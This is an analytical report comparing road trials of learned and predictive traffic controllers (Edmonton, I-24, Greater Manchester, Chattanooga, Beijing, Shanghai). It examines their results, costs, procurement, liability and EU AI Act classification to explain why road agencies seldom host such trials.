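In the road test, the signs at first responded too slowly to sudden congestion. Each speed stayed up for five minutes for the operators' convenience, and the program could change it by at most 10 km/h at a time. When traffic suddenly slowed from 80 to 40 km/h, the signs needed at least 15 minutes to follow. From 17 August, the researchers let the speeds change every minute, which cut the minimum delay to three minutes, but drivers saw more frequent changes.

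Wang and colleagues compared seven afternoons with days in May that had similar traffic counts. Total travel time at the main bottleneck was 7 to 35% lower with the signs. But they used only four days in May as baselines, and the slowest, 14 May, was the baseline for three of the seven afternoons. If each baseline day counts once, the average reduction is about 17%.

Matching days by traffic counts is also risky at a bottleneck, because the counts leave out vehicles waiting in the queue. Demand may have been lower in August, when schools were closed for most of the month, and the counts could still have looked the same.

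Wang and colleagues give figures for the whole corridor only for 12 August, when travel time was 2.6% lower and distance travelled 13.5% higher than on 14 May. These figures imply that average speed rose from 68 to 80 km/h, which would be a large improvement. But the bottleneck carried almost the same traffic on both days, so the extra driving must have taken place elsewhere on the corridor, and the two days were evidently less alike than the matching suggests.

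Similar controllers had done better in simulation. *Exploratory analysis of an optimal variable speed control system* (2022) reports that earlier predictive speed limits based on METANET cut simulated travel time by nearly 20% with a constant flow of arriving vehicles. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 2.6% in Edmonton because the roads and controllers differed.

The city called the pilot a success but did not continue it. Global News' *Whitemud Drive speed suggestion project not moving forward despite success* reports that staff had updated the signs by hand and that the city had no money to automate the work or install permanent signs. The article gives a 30 km/h rise in average peak speed, but the largest increase in the researchers' table is under 20 km/h.

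### Ramp meters and simpler rules

Simpler freeway controllers have been used on real roads for much longer. In autumn 2000, Minnesota switched off about 430 ramp meters around Minneapolis and St Paul for several weeks, after the state legislature demanded a test of whether they worked. The state's evaluation found that freeway traffic volume fell by 9%, travel times rose by 22% and crashes increased by 26%. Few freeway controllers have been tested so directly. Minnesota could do it because the meters were already in service and only had to be turned off.

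Rule-based speed limits are also common, but their results have been mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a 30% drop in collisions and a 22% rise in capacity with a Minnesota system in which operators checked the suggested limits. They also cite a Florida system that made rush-hour congestion worse because detectors failed.

Agencies do install new freeway controls, but most of these follow rules that an engineer can read. Controllers that depend on a model of traffic rarely run on real freeways, whether they calculate with the model directly, as in Edmonton, or learn from it beforehand, as on I-24.

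### Learned freeway control outside Nashville

Zhang and colleagues found no use of learned speed limits on a real highway before their own, and the only learned strategy that He and colleagues found for suppressing stop-and-go waves is the simulated scheme by Han, Hegyi and colleagues. Neither paper was meant to survey trials in every language, so a trial in China, South Korea or elsewhere that an agency described only in a local report could easily be missing from both.

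Some learned driving policies have run on miniature vehicles. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jang and colleagues transferred policies from a simulator to a scale-model road network without further training. Adding random noise to the observations and actions during training cut travel time at a roundabout by 5%, compared with a policy trained without noise. Chalaki and colleagues later got better results by having an adversary choose the disturbances during training, instead of drawing them at random.

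These experiments can test whether a policy copes with imperfect equipment, because they include real motors, sensors and delays, which a simulator may represent badly. Without human drivers, however, they cannot test whether people would slow down in response to a sign.

### Learned signals in Manchester and Cambridge

City traffic lights offer more evidence about learned control on real roads. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, wrote that, to their knowledge, RL signal controllers had never been deployed. They listed four obstacles:

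- unreliable vehicle detection;
- failures and delays in communication between junctions;
- the need to comply with standards and explain decisions;
- road users other than cars.

By then, however, the British company VivaCity had been running traffic signals with a learned controller in Greater Manchester for about two years. Traffic Technology Today (2020) reports that the system went live in early 2020 and controlled three neighbouring junctions in Salford by September. The company says in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* that it trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a microscopic simulation, calibrated with data from its own cameras. By 2021, one policy was controlling five junctions together.

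Chen and colleagues could easily have missed VivaCity's results, which the company published at industry conferences and in the trade press. They found papers on learned signals through academic reviews and the papers those reviews cited. Their claim is too strong if it means that no learned policy had controlled real traffic lights, though one could argue that a trial is not a deployment.

The company reported a 45% reduction in average waiting time in simulation and an early 30% reduction in journey times on key routes in real traffic. These figures measure different things, so the lower one does not show that a third of the benefit was lost on the road. If a journey takes three minutes, one of them spent waiting, cutting the wait by 45% shortens the journey by only 15%, and shortening the journey by 30% would require cutting the wait by 90%. On the same measure, the road result could therefore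 be better than the simulated one, which is a reason to be cautious about it. The article gives no number of days or margin of error, and "key routes" may leave out drivers on other approaches who waited longer.

Later results were more modest. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021) describes plans for a 12-month trial in Cambridge. One of the trial's sites used MOVA, a British system that adjusts the timing at a single junction to the traffic. Connecting Cambridgeshire later reported that VivaCity's system matched a recalibrated version of MOVA on journey times and detected pedestrians and cyclists better. It also reports a 23% cut in journey times at one junction in Salford in 2021, at the end of four years of trials at 15 junctions.

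The difference between the Salford and Cambridge results may have more to do with the old controllers than the new one. VivaCity says that the performance of SCOOT, a British system that coordinates several junctions, often falls by up to 30% over time because few authorities can afford to recalibrate it. A learned controller that beats a neglected system by 30% may be no better than the same system after recalibration. Avoiding manual recalibration is still useful, but it is a different benefit from controlling traffic better than a well-tuned system does.

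The measured benefit depends on the baseline in simulation too. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46% less delay than a fixed timer, but 34% less than signals that respond to waiting vehicles. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses an optimised version of such signals as its baseline and reports reductions of 11 to 32%, depending on the direction of travel. Both papers simulate a single intersection, and the second lists several problems to solve before learned signals are ready for use on real roads.

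Meess, Gerner and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control Optimization*, describe a road deployment that was still being planned in Ingolstadt, Germany. It would start with one intersection and aim to coordinate more than 100. The researchers intended to include a simulation of the actual signal controller in training, so that the policy would learn to work with the equipment it would later use.

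### Eight hours in Chattanooga

Signal controllers that predict traffic but do not learn have also been tested on roads. In *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm*, Wang, Severino and colleagues (2022) controlled four intersections in Chattanooga, Tennessee, for two hours around midday on four days in June 2021. The program estimated the number of waiting vehicles from cameras and GPS data, then sent new green times to the signals roughly every four minutes.

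Between noon and 1 p.m., delay averaged 23% less than in both the week before and the week after. Comparing with both weeks helps rule out a steady trend. But when the researchers used detailed tracks of individual vehicles instead of hourly averages, they estimated a 45% reduction for the same eight hours of control.

### "AI" signals in Beijing and Shanghai

The largest recent projects are in China, but it is unclear whether they use reinforcement learning. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes an "AI traffic police" system that has controlled signals at 62 junctions in the Chaoyang district since June. Its five software agents handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The article reports that delay at the main junctions fell by more than 15% on average, but does not mention reinforcement learning.

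An agent can optimise signals without having learned a policy. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) describes another Beijing system that uses a digital twin and can generate 200 sets of signal timings in 50 seconds. A program could do this with a search that tries many plans in a simulation and keeps the best, which requires no training by trial and error. In the Shanghai government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026), police credit an "AI model" at 360 intersections with raising average speeds by 12.9%, but "model" could refer to several methods.

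These projects show that Chinese cities are willing to let new software control many signals. They are not yet evidence for or against learned policies, and the published percentages come from the companies and authorities that run the systems.

### The trials compared

All the trials in the table except Ingolstadt's were closed-loop, meaning that the controller's decisions reached real traffic.

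| Site and year | Method | Learned? | Operation | Scale | Duration | Compared with | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Freeways** | | | | | | | |
| Minneapolis–St Paul, 2000 | Ramp metering | No | Closed loop | About 430 ramps | Several weeks without meters | Meters on | Travel times 22% longer without meters |
| A12, Netherlands, 2009–10 | Speed limits calculated from wave theory | No | Closed loop | 14 km | 149 days | An assumed uncontrolled jam | 77% of targeted waves disappeared |
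| Edmonton, 2015 | Predictive advisory speeds | No | Closed loop, with operator approval | 5 signs | About 4 weeks | Selected days in May | Corridor travel time down 2.6% on one day |
| I-24, Nashville, 2022 | Cruise control | Yes | Closed loop | Up to 100 cars | 3 mornings with a large fleet | Traffic farther from the test cars | Smaller spread of speeds nearby, cause uncertain |
| I-24, Nashville, since 2024 | Speed limits | Yes | Open loop, then closed loop | 67 signs | Since March 2024 | Old rule on the same data | 88.6% correct warnings, against 74.4% |
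| **City signals** | | | | | | | |
| Greater Manchester, from 2020 | Signal timing | Yes | Closed loop | 15 junctions in all | About 4 years | Existing signals | Journey times down 23% at one junction |
| Cambridge, from 2021 | Signal timing by the same company | Probably | Closed loop | At least 1 junction | 12 months planned | Recalibrated MOVA | Similar journey times |
| Chattanooga, 2021 | Predictive signal timing | No | Closed loop | 4 junctions | 8 hours | Weeks before and after | Delay down 23% or 45%, depending on the data |
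| Ingolstadt, 2022 | Signal timing | Yes | Planned | 1 junction at first | – | – | – |
| Beijing (Chaoyang), 2026 | Software agents | Unclear | Closed loop | 62 junctions | Since June 2026 | Not stated | Delay down more than 15% |
| Shanghai, 2026 | "AI model" | Unclear | Closed loop | 360 junctions | Not stated | Not stated | Speeds up 12.9% |

The results measure different things against baselines of very different quality, so they should not be ranked. The table suggests that the type of road matters as well as the type of controller. Traffic signals with learned control were running in Greater Manchester four years before the learned speed limits on I-24, and predictive freeway control without learning is still rare.

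### Why one junction is easier to test

A junction already has a controller that prevents conflicting green lights, and a learned policy can work within its limits. Meess and colleagues designed their policy this way. For each green phase, engineers set a shortest and a longest permitted time, $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$. The network outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the program converts them into limits for that phase:

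$$a_{\min} = T_{\min} + \sigma_1\,(T_{\max}-T_{\min}), \qquad a_{\max} = a_{\min} + \sigma_2\,(T_{\max}-a_{\min}),$$

rounded to whole numbers. If the engineers allow 10 to 40 seconds and the network outputs 0.2 and 0.5, the green lasts between 16 and 28 seconds, depending on how many vehicles keep arriving. No output can push it outside the range of 10 to 40. On I-24, by contrast, engineers had to write new rules to keep the posted limits consistent from sign to sign.

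Researchers also get results much faster at a junction. A signal with a 90-second cycle completes 242 cycles in about six hours, while the A12 system took 149 days to make 242 interventions. The cycles are not independent, but researchers can still learn within days whether the controller causes long queues.

Switching between controllers is also easier at a junction. Queues there often clear within a few signal cycles, so less congestion carries over from one controller's turn to the other's. At one Manchester junction, VivaCity compared the two kinds of control in live traffic from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., which it calls A/B testing. In Chattanooga, the researchers recorded the existing signal timings before each session and restored them two hours later.

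It also helps if a junction has little influence on its neighbours. The Cambridge planners noted that their Robin Hood junction site operated independently of other junctions. A freeway has no equivalent of an isolated junction for dissolving traffic waves, because a single sign cannot slow 8 km of traffic. Signal trials also do not depend on an uncertain rate of driver compliance.

Junctions have difficulties that freeways lack, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Chen and colleagues say most simulations of learned signals ignore these road users. A city might reject a policy that cuts delay for cars by making people wait longer to cross, even if the data look good.

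A single ramp meter has most of a junction's advantages as a test site. It is a traffic light that most drivers obey, the equipment is often already there, and an engineer can limit how slowly it releases vehicles. The agency could alternate a learned policy with ALINEA from day to day, which would be harder with 67 speed-limit signs. The ramp queue would still need a fixed limit so that it didn't block nearby streets. A test on one ramp would show whether a policy trained in a simulator can find the critical density of a real road, but it would provide little evidence about coordinating 29 ramps, as Belletti and colleagues did in simulation.

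## Why road agencies seldom host trials

A road agency that considers a learned controller usually has a working system already. On I-24, a hand-written rule had been setting speed limits since June 2023, and engineers could explain every limit it posted. The gain from replacing it was uncertain. *A Variable Speed Limit (VSL) System Using an AI-Based Algorithm on I-24* (2024), a US Department of Transportation summary, describes a simulation of an early version of the learned policy. Variation in speed fell by about a third, but total delay rose by 5% in one scenario and 6.5% in a busier one. An agency would be accepting slightly more delay, which commuters notice, for a reduction in crash risk that takes years to confirm.

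Agencies are also more likely to be blamed for a crash they contribute to than credited for one they prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new controller prevents ten crashes a year but contributes to two others, perhaps because drivers brake hard at an unexpected speed limit. There are eight fewer crashes overall, but nobody can identify the people who avoided one, while investigators can trace the two new crashes to a decision in the agency's logs. If managers give a crash they could be blamed for more than five times the weight of a crash prevented, they will turn the controller down. No survey seems to have measured how much weight managers actually give to each.

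The first agency to run a trial also takes a risk, and all the others can learn from the results without taking that risk themselves. Federal grants partly make up for this. FHWA awarded Tennessee $2,617,653 for the I-24 software, aiming to give other states a model to follow, according to its *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Decision Support Tools for Integrated Corridor Management*.

### What the road cost

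The software was a small part of the bill. USDOT's *The Total Cost to Deploy ITS Improvements* (2026) gives this breakdown for I-24:

| Item | Cost (millions of 2023 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Construction of signs, sensors and other roadside equipment | 55.8 |
| Engineering and inspection during construction | 7.2 |
| Design | 5.8 |
| AI software, including the state's share | 5.8 |
| **Total** | **74.5** |
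| Upkeep, per year | 1.0 |

The phase that built the gantries accounts for about $53 million of the total, or roughly $3 million per mile of road with signs. Tennessee did not spend this money to test reinforcement learning. It had planned the corridor by July 2018, when Roads & Bridges' *Tennessee DOT to install first smart corridor on I-24* (2018) reported that the whole project could cost $125 million over 12 years. A university that wants to test a promising speed-limit policy therefore needs an agency that has already bought the signs or is about to.

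Upkeep continues after a research grant ends. The Tennessee Department of Transportation tracks how often equipment is working, how often crews visit for preventive maintenance and how fast they repair faults. It estimates that upkeep costs $1 million a year, based on earlier operating expenses and maintenance contracts, with no separate figure for software engineers or for retraining the policy. The state values 15 years of upkeep at $12.2 million in today's money, more than twice the price of the software. The grant project ended in March 2025, so the department now has to find that money elsewhere.

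A thorough evaluation would be expensive too. The Tennessee Department of Transportation cites a federally funded traffic management system on New York's Long Island Expressway, which cost $35 million to build and $3.5 million to evaluate. The department knows of few formal evaluations of similar projects in the almost 50 years since, and none on that scale. At the same ratio, evaluating the I-24 project would cost about $7.5 million, more than the AI software.

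Forecasts were little help to the state in judging what it would get for its money. The grant proposal, summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Decision Support Tools for Integrated Corridor Management*, predicted that the corridor's new equipment and strategies would reduce crashes by 6–7% and the travel time index (actual travel time divided by the time on an empty road) by 8–9%. Crashes fell by 7%, but the index rose by 5% in one direction and 7% in the other as traffic grew. The proposal attributed nearly 80% of the expected financial benefit to faster travel, whereas the state's final estimate attributed about 95% of the benefit to fewer crashes.

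Even the safety benefit depends heavily on a few rare events. The state estimates crash savings of $29.8 million a year, of which $13.2 million comes from preventing a single fatal crash. Without that $13.2 million, the project's benefit-cost ratio would fall from 4.98 to about 2.8.

### Data, connections and staff

State agencies are interested in AI for traffic control, but they worry about their data. More than 50 members of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) responded to its 2025 survey. According to AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Survey Reviews Impact of AI on Operations*, 77% named traffic management as one of the most critical uses of AI. Asked about challenges and risks, 76% chose data quality and availability, 69% security, 61% reliability, 56% a lack of skilled staff and 47% cost. The survey covers every kind of AI in road operations, so it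 gives only indirect evidence about learned freeway controllers.

New software can lose its advantages when it is connected to an old control room. In Delaware, an AI system took an average of 14.5 minutes to detect freeway incidents, against a target of 10. FHWA attributes most of the delay to the state's existing traffic system. A policy that updates speed limits every 30 seconds would be nearly useless with a connection that slow.

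Few agencies have people who could supervise a learned controller. In June 2025, the National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE), which supports US road operators, brought together 43 practitioners from 28 agencies. The polls in NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025) include these results:

- Two of 29 respondents said their organisation had an AI strategy, and 14 said it was developing one.
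- One of 21 described their organisation as very familiar with uses of AI.
- Three of 20 said their organisation offered AI training.
- Asked who would lead an AI project in traffic operations, nine of 21 chose traffic or engineering staff, five chose consultants, four chose IT staff and three did not know.

Most participants had come to explore and learn, so agencies with more experience may be missing from these numbers. Michigan's information security officer told the meeting that a subject expert must review an AI system's output, and that a quick look before approving it isn't enough. For a speed limit set by a learned controller, the reviewer would need to understand both traffic engineering and machine learning.

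A trial also needs a security review. Florida's transport department sends every AI project through its cybersecurity division, according to AASHTO Journal. This is sensible for speed limits, because anyone who broke into the controller could post 70 mph just ahead of a stationary queue. The Michigan officer suggested testing on a digital copy of the roadside network, which would avoid putting live equipment at risk. Public records of the I-24 project do not seem to include the cost or length of its security review.

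An agency that wants experience with AI has much cheaper options than hosting a freeway trial. Nebraska paid $25,000 each for two pilots that used existing images to find guardrails and pedestrian crossings, according to USDOT's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Projects Focusing on Guardrail Classification and Detection* (2025). If the software misses a guardrail, an employee can correct the list without drivers noticing the mistake.

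### Approval and procurement

Automatic speed limits fit poorly with the AI rules that many states have adopted. Egge, Tate and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs* that nearly all statewide AI policies require a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review an AI system's decision before it takes effect. An operator approving every decision of the I-24 system would have less than half a second for each.

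A state could approve the controller once and let operators override it, but this might not satisfy a strict policy. The question did not arise in Tennessee, because its statewide policy covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and came out in October 2024, seven months after the learned controller began operating the signs.

Approval rules vary widely between states and can change during a trial that lasts several years. Egge and colleagues counted nine states that required approval for at least some uses of AI in November 2025, and 17 that had no statewide policy. Virginia required four levels of approval. Iowa banned AI use in February 2025, after staff in its transport department had begun exploring it, according to NOCoE. By the end of the year, Egge and colleagues found no state with a ban.

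Buying the software is another obstacle. Egge and colleagues expect most agencies to buy AI from vendors instead of building it, so the purchasing contract becomes the main way to control it. Georgia, for example, requires contracts to state who owns the data, including data that a system produces along the way. A university can supply a trained network and a paper about it, but usually can't promise ten years of on-call support. If a vendor controls the agency's traffic management software, that vendor also has to agree to connect the new controller to it.

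The Southwest Research Institute, an independent engineering organisation, developed the I-24 software with Vanderbilt. It was already a partner when Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt, TDOT awarded grant from U.S. Department of Transportation* (2020) announced the project. The engineering consultancy Arcadis managed the corridor's operations in the control room, and another consultancy, Stantec, both managed and evaluated the grant project. Gu and Han write that outside consultants and contractors hold much of the operational data, which makes it hard for independent researchers to obtain. Another agency that wanted impartial evidence before its own trial would have the same difficulty.

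The state bought the roadside equipment and the AI software separately, so when the gantries were late, the software team had no signs to test on. USDOT's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) advises agencies to consider other kinds of contract for such projects, including ones that bring all the partners together from the start.

### Defending a speed limit

It is unclear who would be responsible if a learned controller contributed to a crash. Egge and colleagues call liability for AI "largely uncharted territory" and advise agencies to think carefully about using it for decisions with serious consequences. Participants in the NOCoE meeting said that adoption often depends on approval from an agency's lawyers.

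Suppose a driver brakes for a 40 mph sign and is hit from behind. Under the old I-24 rule, an engineer could tell a court that the slowest speed measured nearby was 38 mph and that the rule rounded it to 40. Under the learned policy, the engineer could produce the five inputs, the network's choice and any correction by the guards. Running the network again on the same inputs would show that the sign had worked as designed, but not that the design was reasonable. The speed-matching guard makes the design easier to defend, because a limit of 40 is easy to justify when traffic is moving at 38. It would be much harder to justify at 65, even if control theory supported it.

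For learned traffic signals, Chen and colleagues add that officials need a way to audit and adjust the plans.

Some controllers need high compliance to reduce delay, but enforcing their speed limits could bring more legal challenges. Gu and Han recommend police patrols or speed cameras on I-24 during congestion, because the signs will lose their effect if drivers get used to ignoring them. With more fines, more drivers would contest them, and the agency would have to explain individual limits more often.

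No court appears to have published a ruling on a speed limit chosen by a learned policy. Lawyers may be overestimating the risk, or agencies may have avoided lawsuits only because they have hosted so few trials.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that this category includes AI systems used as safety components in managing road traffic. Suppliers must manage these systems' risks, document how they work, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

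A learned speed-limit controller would probably be covered. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission (2026) notes that its interpretation is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the law. The draft examples from the European Commission do not mention variable speed limits, but some are close:

| Example | Direct safety function, in the Commission's view? |
|---|---|
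| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| AI that directs traffic and could cause crashes at busy junctions if it failed | Yes |
| AI that analyses traffic flow without directly changing how traffic is managed | No |

The I-24 policy resembles the first two examples because it changes signs without human approval and its main purpose is to prevent rear-end crashes. The case is even clearer for a learned ramp meter, which is itself a traffic light. An open-loop test resembles the third example, because the controller's decisions never reach drivers. A controller that recommends speeds to an operator, as the one in Edmonton did, is harder to classify. In electricity control rooms, the Commission does not count some systems that only advise staff as safety components, but it might treat road traffic differently.

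A hand-written rule may fall outside the Act, since the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. An agency could therefore take on new legal duties by replacing a rule with a learned policy that posts almost the same speed limits.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports, and *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. A controller already in use by then may qualify for a grace period, which the amendment clarifies, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act might discourage future trials in Europe, but its high-risk duties cannot have directly prevented earlier ones.

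The United States does not appear to have a comparable legal category for AI in road traffic. The main federal framework for managing AI risks, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary, although several states have built their own policies on it. A US agency faces fewer fixed duties than a European one will, but it has less guidance on what counts as reasonable care.

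### What researchers gain from a trial

Researchers have reasons of their own to stay in simulation. Training the I-24 policy took about half a day, so a research group could plausibly test a new algorithm and write a paper about it within months. The road project took much longer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The state awards the $45.8 million contract for the second phase, including the gantries |
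| July 2020 | Vanderbilt announces the federal grant |
| January 2021 | Work on the AI software begins |
| June 2023 | The signs go live under the hand-written rule |
| March 2024 | The learned policy takes control |
| March 2025 | Zhang and colleagues publish their results from the road |

Almost five years passed between the grant announcement and the published road results, and the delays had nothing to do with the algorithm's quality. Many doctorates take about that long, so a student whose thesis depended on the gantries would have needed another project. The Vanderbilt team published simulation studies while it waited.

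Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that papers on learned traffic signals often named real-world deployment as a goal for future work. They blamed the lack of deployments on a focus on new methods at the expense of the other things a working system needs, such as reliable detectors and communications. This probably applies to freeways too. A road trial of a simple, well-tested policy may teach more than another algorithm, but it gives researchers less new material to publish per year of work.

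Vanderbilt also had a rare advantage, since it had developed with the state a 276-camera measurement system on the same freeway. Nobody seems to have counted how many universities have such a partner, or how many have looked for one.

### The price of refusing

Agencies have a reasonable case for caution. Drivers on a public road have not volunteered for an experiment, and the agency can't undo a crash. Most of the promised savings are estimates from simulations. Tennessee's results give other states little reason to hurry, because travel times did not improve and nobody has separated the policy's effect on crashes from the signs' effect.

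Researchers can answer that the old system also causes harm. In the test with roadside cameras, the hand-written rule missed about a quarter of the warnings it should have given. The state estimates that congestion on the corridor cost drivers around $38 million in the year after the signs went live, so a controller that cut that cost by 5% would save them about $1.9 million a year. No road data from I-24 show such a saving, and getting such data would require trials.

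The software would pay for itself if the learned system prevented three more crashes a year than the old rule, out of about 1,700. Its $5.8 million price, spread over 15 years at the state's discount rate, comes to about $470,000 a year, and the average crash on the corridor costs roughly $156,000, counting deaths and injuries. This estimate leaves out upkeep and probably overstates the value of each crash prevented, because rear-end crashes are often less serious than average.

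The same calculation supports the agency's doubts. The yearly total typically varies by about 40 crashes by chance, so no trial on one road could detect a difference of three. Even after years of paying for a controller, an agency could not use crash records to determine whether it was worth the money. It would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the share of correct warnings. An open-loop test can provide that evidence without any risk to drivers, so refusing one is hard to justify where the signs and sensors already exist.

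### Institutions or weak technology?

The cost of gantries and other equipment largely explains why so few speed limits set by learned policies have been tried on real roads, but it explains much less about ramp metering. Minneapolis and St Paul had about 430 ramp meters in 2000, and a learned policy could control such meters with few changes to the road. Even so, there seems to be no published road trial of a learned ramp meter.

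One plausible reason is that the technology is weak. In the I-210 simulation, the learned policies did not beat a correctly set ALINEA. An agency whose meters already work well would gain little by switching. Better algorithms could change this, but agencies have few ways to check before a trial whether the simulator used to train a policy is accurate.

Other cases suggest that institutions matter as well. Predictive freeway controllers that involve no learning are also rare on real roads, so neural networks can't be the only reason for agencies' reluctance. Edmonton ended its pilot for lack of money even though the city considered it a success. In Greater Manchester, where the junctions already had signals and a company supplied and supported the software, a learned controller was running by 2020. On I-24, the state had already paid for the signs, a federal grant covered half the software,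 and the policy was less sensitive to simulator errors because its goal was modest. There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions were essential.

There is little evidence about agencies' motives. The 2025 surveys cover AI in general, and many respondents had little experience with it. None of the surveys discussed here includes a question about whether an agency has ever turned down a trial of a learned freeway controller. If researchers have rarely proposed one, the lack of trials is due less to agencies' caution than it seems, and more to the rewards researchers get for staying in simulation.
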